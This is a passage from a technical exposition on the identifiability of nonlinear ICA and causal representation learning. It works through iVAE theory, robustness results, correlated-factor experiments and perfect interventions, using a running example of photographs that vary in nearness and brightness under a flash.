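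This step removes the linear map, which may still mix the true and learned variables through a and b. The left-hand side, z1², is smallest wherever z1 = 0, which is a line in the plane of nearness and brightness. If a and b were both positive, the right-hand side would be smallest only at the point z̃1 = z̃2 = 0, but an invertible map can't turn a line into a point. If either were negative, the right-hand side would have no smallest value. So one of them must be zero, and z1 depends on only one learned variable. In this Gaussian example, z1 and that learned variable can differ only in scale and sign.

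The last step works for any non-monotonic sufficient statistic, one that neither always rises nor always falls. When k is 2 or more, Khemakhem and colleagues instead use cross-derivatives, much as in the proof of the variability theorem. Both versions require some smoothness of the mixing function and recover the latent variables up to elementwise maps.

The third step alone recovers only sufficient statistics, and some simpler methods share this limitation. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, trains a network to recognise which segment of a time series an observation comes from. In the simplest models it recovers only the squares of the latent variables, so an object one unit nearer than average gets the same value as one that is one unit farther away. Requiring the learned features to be an invertible function of x avoids this.

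### Gaussian means, Gaussian variances and a corrected claim

If the sessions change only the means of Gaussian latent variables, the sufficient statistic is z itself. The first three steps of the proof still work and give z = Az̃ + c, which excludes every nonlinear alternative. The fourth step fails because z has no smallest value. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no other argument could replace this step, because rotating the latent variables along with their means gives the same data. Shifts in the mean alone therefore cannot rule out the 45-degree rotation.

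Linear ICA can find the missing matrix A if the latent variables also meet its conditions in the pooled data. For time-contrastive learning, the corresponding argument assumes that the number of segments grows without limit and that their distributions vary at random. Khemakhem and colleagues consider this unrealistic when there are only a few segments.

The two papers treat changes in the variance differently. For a Gaussian with mean zero, the log density has slope −z/σ² and curvature −1/σ². Because the slope is always z times the curvature, each latent variable can contribute only one independent direction to the difference vectors, so n latent variables can't supply the 2n directions that the variability condition requires. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove that the condition fails for every exponential family with k = 1, and for these families they guarantee recovery of the sufficient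 statistics only up to a linear map. Khemakhem and colleagues then show that n + 1 suitable values of u are enough for elementwise recovery if the statistics aren't monotonic, so the variability condition is sufficient but not necessary.

When the mean and the variance both change, the iVAE theorem for k = 2 covers the family and gives elementwise recovery from 2n + 1 suitable values of u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner seem to contradict this when they remark that the family is also too simple for their theorem, because the second derivative of the statistic z is zero. But their formal condition requires only that the first and second derivatives of the different statistics are not all proportional. For z and z² these derivatives are (1, 0) and (2z, 2), which are not proportional, so the family appears to satisfy the condition and the remark looks like a slip.

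The iVAE paper contained a more serious error. The published version claimed that the identifiability result extends to discrete observations, such as pixels that are either black or white. Khemakhem and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. The theorem requires different latent vectors to give different noise-free observations, which is impossible when a continuous latent variable has infinitely many values and there are only finitely many possible black-and-white images. The researchers still report simulations with 100 observed and 10 latent variables, which they say "strongly suggest" that identifiability is possible for discrete data, but a proof would need a different argument.

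### Why the data alone cannot supply u

The latent variables are usually not conditionally independent given u if u is computed from x, for instance by sorting photographs into groups according to some measurement of their pixels. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show why with a simple example in which u is the observed variable x1 = z1 + z2. Among all observations with the same u, z1 = u − z2, so each latent variable determines the other. They are therefore completely dependent given u, even if they are independent overall.

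More generally, the auxiliary variable u must contain information that is not in x. If we could always compute a suitable u from x, then x alone would identify the latent variables, and the negative results of the last section show that it does not.

A photograph may still give a clue to its session. Suppose each session has its own backdrop, and the backdrop is a separate latent variable. Nearness and brightness are then independent within each group of photographs that share a backdrop, even though the backdrop is visible in the picture. But the researcher has to know that the backdrop is separate from the other latent variables, and can't learn this from the distribution of x. In a time series where each latent variable depends only on its own past, the previous observation is a safer variable to condition on, because it isn't a function of the current observation.

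### Simulations with known latent variables

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions of their theorem. They generated 40 segments of 1,000 observations each and used the segment number as u. Within a segment, the latent variables were independent Gaussians with mean zero. They drew a separate variance for each variable in each segment, at random between 0.5 and 3. They then used a four-layer neural network to mix the latent variables into five observed ones, and added a little noise.

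They compared the iVAE with an ordinary VAE and with two variants designed for disentanglement, the β-VAE and the β-TC-VAE. With five latent variables, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. The researchers only plot the other three models' scores, but report that all three failed to recover the latent variables. The gap grew as the number of latent variables increased from two to five.

The latent variables had a mean of zero in every segment, so the segment number gives no information about whether a particular value is above or below average. The iVAE must therefore have unmixed the observations, because it could not have reached its high correlations from u alone. The comparison still favors the theory, because the data came from the assumed family of distributions and six suitable segments would have been enough for the theorem.

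Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner ran a similar test of their contrastive method, with five latent variables and about 65,000 data points on a two-dimensional grid, using each point's position on the grid as u. They did not force the learned features to be invertible, as their theorem requires, but the method still performed about as well as time-contrastive learning. They take this as some support for their guess that only the proof needs the requirement.

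With real data, one can check only whether the result is plausible. Khemakhem and colleagues analysed scans of one man's brain taken on 84 successive days, using the day as u, and inferred which of six regions in and around the hippocampus influence each other. The iVAE found two direct connections that are anatomically impossible, but both could be explained as indirect effects. Time-contrastive learning also found impossible connections, which could not be explained that way. This favours the iVAE but does not measure how well it recovered the latent variables.

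### When the premises hold only approximately

These theorems all concern the exact distribution of the data and a perfectly trained model. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the iVAE finds the true parameters, up to the equivalence class, if the data are infinite, training reaches the best possible solution, and the encoder can represent the true distribution of z given x and u. In their experiments, the encoder describes this distribution as a Gaussian with uncorrelated components. When there is little noise, this Gaussian is accurate only if the latent variables move the observation in roughly perpendicular directions, and a random neural network does not guarantee that they do. The high MCC suggests that the mismatch did little harm in these experiments.

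A different experiment shows how training can fall short of the theory. It used two-dimensional data in which x2 equals z2 and the mean of z2 differs strongly between segments, while x1 mixes both latent variables. Time-contrastive learning could recognise the segments well from x2 alone, so it never learned to unmix x1. The theory behind the method assumes the best possible classifier, which would have to learn the exact densities. The iVAE fits the distribution of all the observed variables, so it could not rely on x2 alone, and it recovered the latent variables.

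Small violations of the assumptions can have small or large effects, depending on how much u changes. Suppose again that nearness and brightness are standard Gaussians in the first session. In the second, the variance of nearness is v and that of brightness is 1, but the two have a covariance of 0.05 instead of the assumed 0. A model that insists on independence in both sessions will rotate the true variables by an angle θ with

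tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05/(v − 1).

If v = 4, the angle is about 1 degree and the error hardly matters, but if v = 1.1, the angle is 22.5 degrees, halfway to complete mixing. The identifiability theorem applies equally to both cases, because it requires only that the variances change differently. Limited data have a similar effect. With v = 1.1 and about 440 photographs in the second session, chance alone typically produces a sample covariance of around 0.05 between independent variables.

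Robustness theorems would give general bounds on such errors, but few exist for nonlinear mixing. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show that some identifiability results fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions. These include results for polynomial and piecewise linear mixing, because such functions can come arbitrarily close to wrong solutions, as Manring and Huang's analytic networks can on a bounded region. In one test, Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data from two Gaussian latent variables with a piecewise linear function that approximates a swirl like the disc rotation in the last section. In theory, this function is identifiable up to a linear map, but when they started a VAE at the correct solution, training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data, which fitted almost as well.

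They also prove that the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map and a small error when the mixing function is close to a local isometry, a function that preserves the lengths of small movements and the angles between them. They measure closeness by comparing the derivatives of the function and its inverse with the nearest rotation at each point and integrating the differences. If the latent variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, a second result on slightly nonlinear ICA shows that each one can be approximately recovered.

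Buchholz and Schölkopf's result doesn't establish how robust the iVAE is, because it has no auxiliary variable and they explicitly leave out violations of independence and the effects of finite samples. It also covers only a narrow class of mixing functions, which excludes the bright disc example in the last section.

Lyu and Fu (2022) point out that the earlier analyses assume unlimited data and networks that can represent any function. Their paper, *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, provides a first analysis of generalized contrastive learning without these assumptions.

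Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a much sharper result. To reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, the required number of observations is said to be proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of latent variables. Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent distributions for two values of u, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart. If this were correct, halving the error would take four times as much data.

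But the formula can't hold in general, because a positive Δ does not guarantee identifiability. In the example with camera tilt, the sessions differ in the variance of nearness, so Δ is positive, but brightness and tilt can still be rotated into each other. A 45-degree rotation of those two gives an MCC of (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3, or about 0.80, and no number of photographs would reveal the mistake. One of the lemmas also wrongly assumes that the difference between a model's loss and the best model's loss is non-negative for every observation, when only the average difference has to be.

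Jiang's experiments do not confirm the predicted relation between error and sample size either. The error should shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so ten times as much data should reduce it by 68 per cent. In the best of 15 configurations, the fitted exponent was −0.0014 instead of −0.5, a reduction of only 0.3 per cent. Jiang attributes this to the limits of practical training and reports close agreement with the predicted effects of d and Δ. Even so, the formula is not a safe way to decide how much data to collect. Simulations are a better guide for now. In one, the iVAE took 40,000 observations to reach an MCC above 0.95, with only five latent variables and data that met its assumptions.

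## What conditional independence does not prove

More data and better training bring a model closer to the variables that are independent given u, which may not be the variables a researcher wants. So far, nearness and brightness have been independent within each session, and finding the independent variables has meant finding those two. Once one of them influences the other, this is no longer true.

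### Noise terms in place of causes and effects

Suppose the photographer uses a flash, somewhat stronger than the one in the first section:

z2 := 0.8 z1 + 0.6 n.

The noise term n is the part of brightness that nearness does not explain, such as how reflective the object's surface is. In an ordinary session, z1 and n are independent standard Gaussians. In a second session, the photographer moves around more, and the variance of z1 rises to 4. In a third, the surfaces vary more, and the variance of n rises to 4. Three sessions with these variances are enough for the iVAE theorem.

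Within a session, the covariance of nearness (z1) and brightness is 0.8 times the variance of nearness, which is never zero. Nearness and brightness therefore violate the assumption of conditional independence, but nearness and n satisfy it. The photographs are also a smooth invertible function of nearness and n, g(z1, n) = f(z1, 0.8 z1 + 0.6 n). So the theorem applies to nearness and n, and a model that meets its conditions recovers those two variables, with no coordinate that corresponds to brightness, however many photographs there are.

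It is easy to confuse n with brightness, because sorting objects at the same distance by n also sorts them by brightness. But a near object with z1 = 1 and n = −1 has brightness 0.2, while a distant one with z1 = −1 and n = 1 has brightness −0.2. The near object is brighter, although the distant one is two units higher on the coordinate for n. Someone who knew the true nearness and brightness and computed the MCC in an ordinary session would get (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80. They might blame imperfect training, even though the model has found exactly what the theorem guarantees.

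These coordinates can still be useful for generating photographs. Raising n brightens the object without moving it. Raising the nearness coordinate moves the object closer and also brightens it by 0.8 per unit, as the flash would. Moving the object at constant brightness requires changing both coordinates.

The same thing happens in larger models. In any structural causal model without cycles, we can substitute the equations into each other until every variable is a function of the noise terms alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues use this to treat the noise terms as the independent components. A variable with no causes in the model, such as nearness here, depends only on its own noise term, so nonlinear ICA can recover it. For every other variable, nonlinear ICA recovers that variable's noise term instead.

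In *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe this as the mixing function absorbing the causal influence. They show that a model in which z1 influences z2 produces the same data as one with no arrow between the latent variables and a mixing function that adds z1 back in. They prove that in linear Gaussian models an effect is unidentifiable whenever the weight of one of its causes is the same for all values of u, as the 0.8 is here. The effect may still be unidentifiable when the weight changes. If the strength of the flash varies between 0.6 and 1, we can replace brightness with z2 − 0.6 z1, and the strength then varies between 0 and 0.4.

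To exclude such replacements, Liu and colleagues require a reference condition in which the causal influence vanishes, such as a session without flash. In cell imaging, a compound that blocks an interaction between two proteins could provide this condition. They claim that the reference condition makes the latent variables identifiable up to order, scale and a shift.

The condition as stated appears too weak. Suppose nearness and brightness have equal variances when the flash is off. The 45-degree rotation then also gives uncorrelated variables in that session. In every other session, a linear Gaussian model with suitable weights and noise variances fits the rotated variables just as well, so the data do not rule them out. The proof outline uses nonlinear ICA to recover the noise terms. Nonlinear ICA assumes a fixed mixing function, but here the function from noise terms to photographs changes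 with the flash. Several sessions without flash would solve the problem if the variances of nearness and brightness changed in different proportions across them, because the iVAE theorem would then apply to those sessions alone and recover brightness itself.

### The same independence in different causal graphs

Now let u be the reading L of a light meter placed on the object, and split the noise into two parts. The flash varies a little from shot to shot (a), and surfaces differ in how much light they reflect (b):

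L := 0.8 z1 + 0.36 a,  z2 := L + 0.48 b.

If a and b are independent standard Gaussians, 0.36 a + 0.48 b has the same distribution as 0.6 n, so this is still the flash example. Nearness affects brightness only through L, the light that reaches the object, so the two are independent given L. The auxiliary variable L lies on the causal path between them.

In a different scenario, the photographer works in daylight and steps closer when the light is strong. The light is now a common cause of nearness and brightness:

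z1 := 1.04 L + 0.41 c,  z2 := L + 0.48 b,

where c is another standard Gaussian and L has the same variance as before, 0.77. Apart from rounding, the joint distribution of L, z1 and z2 is also the same, and nearness and brightness are again independent given L. But moving the object one unit nearer raises its brightness by 0.8 with the flash and has no effect in daylight.

This does not depend on the Gaussians. By Bayes' rule,

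p(z1) p(u|z1) p(z2|u) = p(u) p(z1|u) p(z2|u)

for any distributions, so we can rewrite every path through u as a common cause. The identifiability theorems use only p(z|u), which is the same in both cases. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner accordingly give u no particular causal role.

The assumption does exclude some causal graphs. A direct arrow between two latent variables makes them dependent given u, unless several effects cancel. They are usually also dependent given u if both influence it. Suppose an editor labels a photograph "publish" if the object is near enough or bright enough. A distant object in a published photograph must then be bright, so nearness and brightness are dependent given the label. People who assign class labels by looking at the pictures can easily create this dependence.

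The path and the common cause belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Liu and colleagues identify the graph among the latent variables only up to such a class, even after recovering the variables themselves. To identify the full graph, they also assume that the parameters of each variable's equation change independently of the parameters of its causes' equations. Interventions can also show which way the causation runs.

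### Another auxiliary variable, another decomposition

The session number and the light reading are both reasonable choices for u, but they make different pairs of variables independent. With the variances of an ordinary session, the correlations are:

| Pair of variables | Given the session | Given the light reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness and brightness | 0.80 | 0 |
| Nearness and n | 0 | −0.56 |

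The negative correlation arises because a near object can have a given light reading only if the flash was weak, and the strength of the flash is part of n. The conditional independence assumption holds for nearness and n when u is the session, and for nearness and brightness when u is the light reading. Both choices of u are valid, but for the theorem to single out brightness, the light reading would also have to change the variances, and in these equations it changes only the means.

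Recording the same auxiliary variable more coarsely can change which variables are conditionally independent. Suppose there is no flash, and nearness and brightness are independent with variance 1 in each of two equally large indoor sessions. Their means are both 1 in the first session and both −1 in the second. If the researcher records only "indoors", the pooled variables have variance 2 and covariance 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are independent in the pooled data, because only one of them has a mean that differs between the sessions. The rotated variables would therefore satisfy the independence assumption of a model trained with the coarser label, while the true variables would not.

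### What a test of independence can refute

One can check the assumption after training by testing whether the recovered coordinates are independent within each session. If they are clearly dependent and the model was well trained, the assumption is false for this choice of u. But the flash example passes the test, because z1 and n are independent in every session. The result would be the same if surfaces varied and there were no flash.

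Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) show in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* when the test can fail. They prove that if the latent variables influence each other and these influences change enough between sessions, no coordinates that fit the data are independent in all sessions. Suppose the strength of the flash is 0.8 in one session, 0.4 in another and 0 in a third, with all other variances at 1. The coordinate z2 − 0.8 z1 is uncorrelated with nearness in the first session, but its correlation with nearness is −0.55 in the second and −0.80 in the third. For any two of these sessions, some pair of linear combinations is independent in both, but no pair is independent in all three.

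Under some technical conditions, the theorem also excludes nonlinear coordinates, but this requires more sessions, at least six for two latent variables and one arrow. Across these sessions, the slopes and curvatures of the log density and the interaction between the two variables must all change in linearly independent ways. A flash of constant strength never meets this condition, because the interaction is always −0.8 times the curvature for brightness. The test therefore can't detect a causal influence that stays the same across sessions.

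Independence can mislead in economics too, where researchers use linear ICA to separate the shocks that drive an economy. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) constructs two observed series, Y1 = X + U and Y2 = X + γ(U), from independent shocks X and U. For a suitable smooth function γ and suitable non-Gaussian shocks, Y1 and Y2 are also independent. Both shocks affect both series, but linear ICA attributes all the variation in Y1 to one shock and all the variation in Y2 to the other, and a test of independence would not detect the error.

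### Experiments with correlated factors

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) is an early large study of how trained models behave when the factors in their data are correlated. Its VAEs had no auxiliary variable, so the study concerns ordinary rather than conditional independence. The prior in such a model treats the latent variables as independent, so if each coordinate matched one true factor, the model would also generate combinations that never occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, when the factors are correlated, a model of this kind can reach the best possible likelihood only if its representation is entangled. When the factors are independent, the disentangled solution is as good as the entangled ones.

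The researchers sampled images from three standard collections so that one pair of factors was correlated, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. They set the strength of the correlation with a parameter σ, where 0.2 makes the relationship between the two factors nearly linear and infinity leaves them independent. They trained the six methods that Locatello and colleagues had tested, each with six penalty strengths and five random seeds, for a total of 180 models per data set. This part of the study used 2,880 models, and experiments with extra supervision brought the total to 4,260.

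To measure the effect, they used a score for how hard it is to separate two factors in the representation. The table gives the mean score for the correlated pair, with the median for all other pairs in brackets:

| Image collection | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
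| MPI3D | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The score rises with the correlation in all three datasets, but the increase is large only for Shapes3D. The proposition about likelihood applies to all three, so it does not predict how badly a given model will do. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

In the best of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D images, one coordinate followed the line along which size and angle vary together, and another followed the smaller variation across that line. The flash example has similar coordinates. In an ordinary session, the sum and difference of nearness and brightness, each divided by √2, are independent, with variances 1.8 and 0.2. With only one session, this pair fits the data as well as nearness and n do.

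The model could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had almost no chance of occurring in training. It had kept the information about both factors and lacked only separate coordinates for them, so a few labels helped considerably. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two entangled coordinates to the true factors reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15, twice that of the other pairs. A linear correction also failed in some settings, such as when the factors had no natural order.

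Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better and often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data. Each pair shows one factor changing while the other stays fixed, which separate images can't show, however many there are.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the latent variables do cause each other. They used four variables, arranged either in a chain or so that two variables cause a third, which causes the fourth, and they changed the causal weights and the noise from one domain to the next. Their method looks for a graph with few arrows instead of making the coordinates independent. In most cases each learned coordinate corresponded closely to one true variable, and the researchers report that the method recovered the causal structure. They present the matches as scatter plots, without scores that would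 allow a comparison with other methods.

Their theory guarantees less than these results suggest. Two true variables may remain mixed if they are directly linked and one of them has no other neighbours. In a chain of four, this can affect the first and last variables but not the middle two. If nearness and brightness are the only variables, the theorem does not guarantee that they can be separated, even if the flash changes enough.

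### Two ways to allow dependence

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, replace conditional independence with a weaker assumption. Their framework, independently modulated component analysis (IMCA), requires

p(z|u) = μ(z) exp(Σi Ti(zi) · λi(u) − Γ(u)).

Here μ can be any positive function of all the latent variables, so they may depend on each other. The auxiliary variable u acts only through the sum, in which each term contains one latent variable, and Γ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. So u may change each variable separately, but μ, which links them, must stay the same for every value of u. If μ is a product of functions of one latent variable each, the model reduces to that of the iVAE. Otherwise, the latent variables are still identifiable up to elementwise maps under similar conditions on the statistics Ti and the values of u.

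The researchers tested this on five latent variables with a fixed Gaussian dependence and segments that changed each variable separately. Their method recovered the latent variables better than iVAE and time-contrastive learning did, especially when the mixing network had four layers instead of two. The three methods performed similarly on conditionally independent variables. As in the earlier simulations, the data satisfied the theorem's assumption exactly.

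One might expect IMCA to recover brightness in the flash example, but it does not. The log density of nearness and brightness contains the interaction term

0.8 z1 z2 / (0.36 var n).

IMCA requires this term to be constant, but it changes with the variance of n. If the variance doubled, the strength of the flash would also have to double, from 0.8 to 1.6, to keep it constant. There is no reason why more varied surfaces should make the flash stronger. Nearness and n satisfy the assumption without that coincidence, so IMCA recovers those variables. IMCA is better suited to a dependence that the auxiliary variable doesn't affect.

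*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) gives each latent variable its own auxiliary variable, called its context. Once a variable's context is known, the other latent variables and their contexts must not help predict that variable. The contexts may depend on each other. For a sequence, the context of a value is all the other values of the same signal, so the researcher doesn't have to supply the auxiliary variable u. In a video, for example, the context of an object's nearness in one frame is its nearness in all the other frames. Given that context, the object's brightness must not improve the prediction of its nearness.

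Liu proves elementwise identifiability if the signals depend on their contexts in sufficiently different ways. Two Gaussian signals whose conditional distributions given their contexts are the same after rescaling can still be rotated into each other. In a demonstration, two signals depended on a common angle and together traced a heart. After linear mixing, linear ICA returned a tilted heart and the iVAE lost the shape. One version of the new method recovered the heart, and another distorted it somewhat.

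For sequences, however, the assumption is stricter than it looks. Liu points out that if all combinations of values are possible, it is equivalent to the signals being independent as whole sequences. A random angle that affected both signals would violate it. But if the angle is a fixed function of time, the signals can be independent sequences and still look dependent in a plot that pools all time points. The flash also violates the assumption, because an object's nearness in a frame helps predict its brightness in that frame.

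### Noise terms as a step towards the causal graph

Noise terms are still useful for finding out what causes what, and *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (2019) recovers them for this purpose. Its method uses two measured variables, one of which causes the other, and data collected under different conditions that change the noise. Nonlinear ICA, with the condition as u, recovers the two noise terms. The researcher then tests each measured variable for independence from each noise term. The cause is independent of the effect's noise term, but the effect depends on both noise terms.

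If someone had measured nearness and brightness directly, the correlations in an ordinary session would be:

| Measured variable | First noise term (z1) | Second noise term (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | 1 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Three of the four tests should find dependence, and the one that finds independence identifies nearness as the cause. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard this as proof that the causal direction is identifiable for arbitrary nonlinear relationships, provided the data meet the assumptions of nonlinear ICA. The argument depends on elementwise recovery. If the recovered noise terms were rotated by 45 degrees, nearness would correlate with both at 0.71 in absolute value, and none of the tests would find independence.

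*Causal Mosaic* (2020) also uses recovered noise terms to tell cause from effect. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) applies nonlinear ICA to noise terms, with the environment as u, to help find which variables an unknown intervention has changed.

A hidden common cause of the measured variables makes the noise terms dependent, so the four tests no longer work. If that dependence is the same under all conditions, IMCA applies, and Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that the direction is still identifiable. They suggest that comparing likelihoods might find it, but give no worked-out method.

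The tests also require measurements of the variables whose causal relation is in question. In the photographs, nearness and brightness are both latent, and nonlinear ICA supplies only nearness and n. To use the tests, someone would first have to measure the brightness of the objects in at least some of the photographs.

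## When recovered variables can be called causal

Researchers who can't measure the brightness of the objects may still be able to control it. The right kind of control makes brightness identifiable and also shows that nearness affects brightness, not the other way round. Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to learn both the latent variables and the graph of arrows among them. A researcher can learn either one without the other. In the light-meter example, the flash and the daylight gave the same joint distribution of nearness, brightness and light, so even knowing all three variables would not have revealed the graph.

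### A known graph with an unknown variable

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, study soft interventions on one latent variable at a time, including changes to its noise term. They assume the mixing function is a polynomial of a certain form, so data without interventions already identify the latent variables up to a linear map. The remaining task is to find which weighted sums of the recovered variables correspond to the individual latent variables.

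The light of a flash falls off with the square of the distance, so a more realistic equation for brightness would be slightly curved:

z2 := 0.8 z1 + 0.1 z1² + 0.6 n.

As in the last section, the variance of nearness rises from 1 to 4 in a session when the photographer moves around more, and the variance of n rises to 4 in a session when the surfaces vary more. Any weighted sum a z1 + b z2 has a mean of 0.1b in an ordinary session and 0.4b when the photographer moves more. If b is not zero, its distribution therefore changes in that session, and it also changes when the surfaces vary more. Of these sums, only multiples of nearness change in just one of the two sessions.

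An intervention on another variable can't affect a variable that has no causes. If there were no arrow between nearness and the other variable, two different sums would be unaffected in this way. Only one is, so nearness is the cause and the other variable is its effect. With more variables, Zhang and colleagues first find the ones without causes, then set them aside and repeat the search among the rest.

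This determines the graph but not the second variable. Brightness plus nearness, z2 + z1, is also an effect of nearness, and varying the surfaces changes only its noise. The same is true of brightness plus almost any other multiple of nearness. According to the paper, general soft interventions always permit such sums, so the latent variables are not individually identifiable.

In larger graphs, even recovering the arrows requires a further assumption, because the argument above shows only which variables lie upstream of which. Suppose a third variable depends on the first two only through their sum. If we replace the second variable with that sum, the direct arrow from the first variable to the third disappears, and the data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues recover the full graph by assuming that such coincidences do not occur.

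### Three graphs for the same photographs

With the original flash equation, z2 := 0.8 z1 + 0.6 n, the same two sessions do not determine the graph either. Each row of this table describes all the photographs correctly:

| Latent variables | Arrow | Photographer moves more | Surfaces vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness, brightness | Nearness → brightness | Changes nearness | Changes the noise in brightness |
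| Nearness, n | None | Changes nearness | Changes n |
| n, brightness | n → brightness | Changes the noise in brightness | Changes n |

In the last row, brightness is still 0.6 n + 0.8 z1, but n is now its cause and nearness is its noise term. In every row, each session changes exactly one equation. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar pair of models with opposite arrows, in which the interventions shift the means. Their theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it requires that no weighted sum cancel the effect of an intervention on the variables downstream. Here, subtracting 0.8 z1 from brightness cancels that effect completely.

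### Setting the brightness with a lamp

Now the photographer switches off the flash and lights each object with its own lamp, so that brightness follows a standard Gaussian distribution independent of distance. This is a perfect intervention on brightness, and it rules out two of the three rows.

The model in the second row, which uses nearness and n, still computes n as (z2 − 0.8 z1)/0.6. In the lamp session, n correlates with nearness at −0.62. A perfect intervention on either variable would have left them independent, so the lamp can't be a perfect intervention on either one. In the third row, n and brightness now correlate at 0.78, so the lamp can't be a perfect intervention on brightness. A perfect intervention on n would have left its influence on brightness unchanged, but the slope has fallen from 0.6 to 0.37, so that is ruled out too. The lamp can be a perfect intervention on one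 variable only in the first row.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, turn this idea into a theorem for any number of latent variables, with no restriction on the form of the causal equations. The mixing function only has to be smooth and invertible. For each latent variable, the theorem requires a pair of sessions with two different perfect interventions on it. The researcher has to know how many latent variables there are and which sessions form a pair, but not which variable each pair affects. This could happen if an experimenter runs the same procedure at two settings without knowing exactly what it changes.

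Suppose that the mean brightness is 0 in a dim lamp session and 1 in a bright one, with a variance of 1 in both. As in the iVAE proof, the unknown stretching of the space around a photograph cancels when we divide its densities in the two sessions. The density of nearness cancels too, because it is the same in both:

log [p_bright(x) / p_dim(x)] = z2 − 1/2.

The ratio of a photograph's likelihood in the bright session to its likelihood in the other session thus depends only on its brightness. Any other model that fits the data must give the same ratio. If that model also treats the two sessions as perfect interventions on one of its own coordinates, its ratio depends only on that coordinate. Brightness is therefore a function of that single learned coordinate.

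For other distributions, the ratio of the two densities must have a non-zero slope everywhere. A shift in the mean of a Gaussian satisfies this condition, but a change in variance alone does not, because the ratio then has zero slope at the mean.

The same calculation applies to nearness when the photographer draws the distances at random in two further sessions, with a different average in each. Nearness is then also a function of a single learned coordinate. This coordinate must differ from the one for brightness, because otherwise the map between true and learned variables would not be invertible. The theorem works with unknown targets because each pair of sessions singles out one coordinate, and different variables get different coordinates.

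The last step is to determine the arrows of the causal graph. When the photographer sets the distance at random, nearness and brightness remain correlated with the flash on but are independent with the lamps. The graph for the flash therefore needs an arrow from nearness to brightness, since without one the two would be independent there as well. In general, this step requires faithfulness, the assumption that the variables have no independences except those that follow from the graph.

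Shifts in the mean alone could not rule out a rotation of Gaussian latent variables. They are sufficient here because the researcher also knows that each pair of sessions differs in only one variable. A 45-degree rotation would violate this condition, because a shift in brightness would then change both coordinates.

The interventions also have to be perfect. Suppose that the flash stays on in both sessions of a pair, and that in one of them the photographer adds the same amount of brightness, 1 unit, to every object. The log ratio is then

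(z2 − 0.8 z1 − 0.5)/0.36 = (0.6 n − 0.5)/0.36,

which depends only on n. The same calculation now recovers the noise term in place of brightness.

### What perfect interventions leave undetermined

Under these conditions, the latent variables are identifiable up to elementwise invertible maps, and the graph up to a matching relabelling of its nodes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data alone can't narrow this equivalence class further. For example, if we replace brightness by its cube, every intervention on brightness has a counterpart on the cube that produces the same photographs and changes no additional variables.

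The statement "moving an object one unit nearer raises its brightness by 0.8" is not identifiable, because the units are arbitrary. But the strength of an arrow is identifiable if its measure does not depend on units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and the one produced by cutting the arrow and giving the effect an independent copy of the cause as input. For the flash, this is −½ log(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51, on any scale for nearness and brightness.

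Two perfect interventions per variable is a demanding requirement. For two latent variables, one each is provably enough if the researcher also has an ordinary session and knows that it is ordinary. This case is harder because a model might swap the targets and explain the lamp session as a change in the cause. The density ratios then no longer force each variable to depend on one coordinate.

To exclude this, the theorem adds a condition. Let r be the density of an object's brightness given its nearness under the lamp, divided by the same conditional density under the flash. Some continuous function of r must have a different average in the ordinary session than in the session that changes nearness. The researchers argue that only fine-tuned mechanisms would violate this condition, and there is little reason to expect a photographer's movements to be tuned to the lamps. The theorem does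 not extend to three or more variables.

The experiments on the two-variable case used 50 simulated data-generating processes. For each process, one model was trained with the correct graph and intervention targets, and several were trained with incorrect ones. In most cases, the correct model had the highest likelihood on held-out data, and only the correct models reliably reached an MCC close to 1. In a test with three variables, one intervention on each and a known causal order, the model with the correct targets generally had the highest likelihood. This suggests that the second intervention on each variable may matter less in practice than in the proof, but the test covered only simulated data.

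### Interventions that change several variables together

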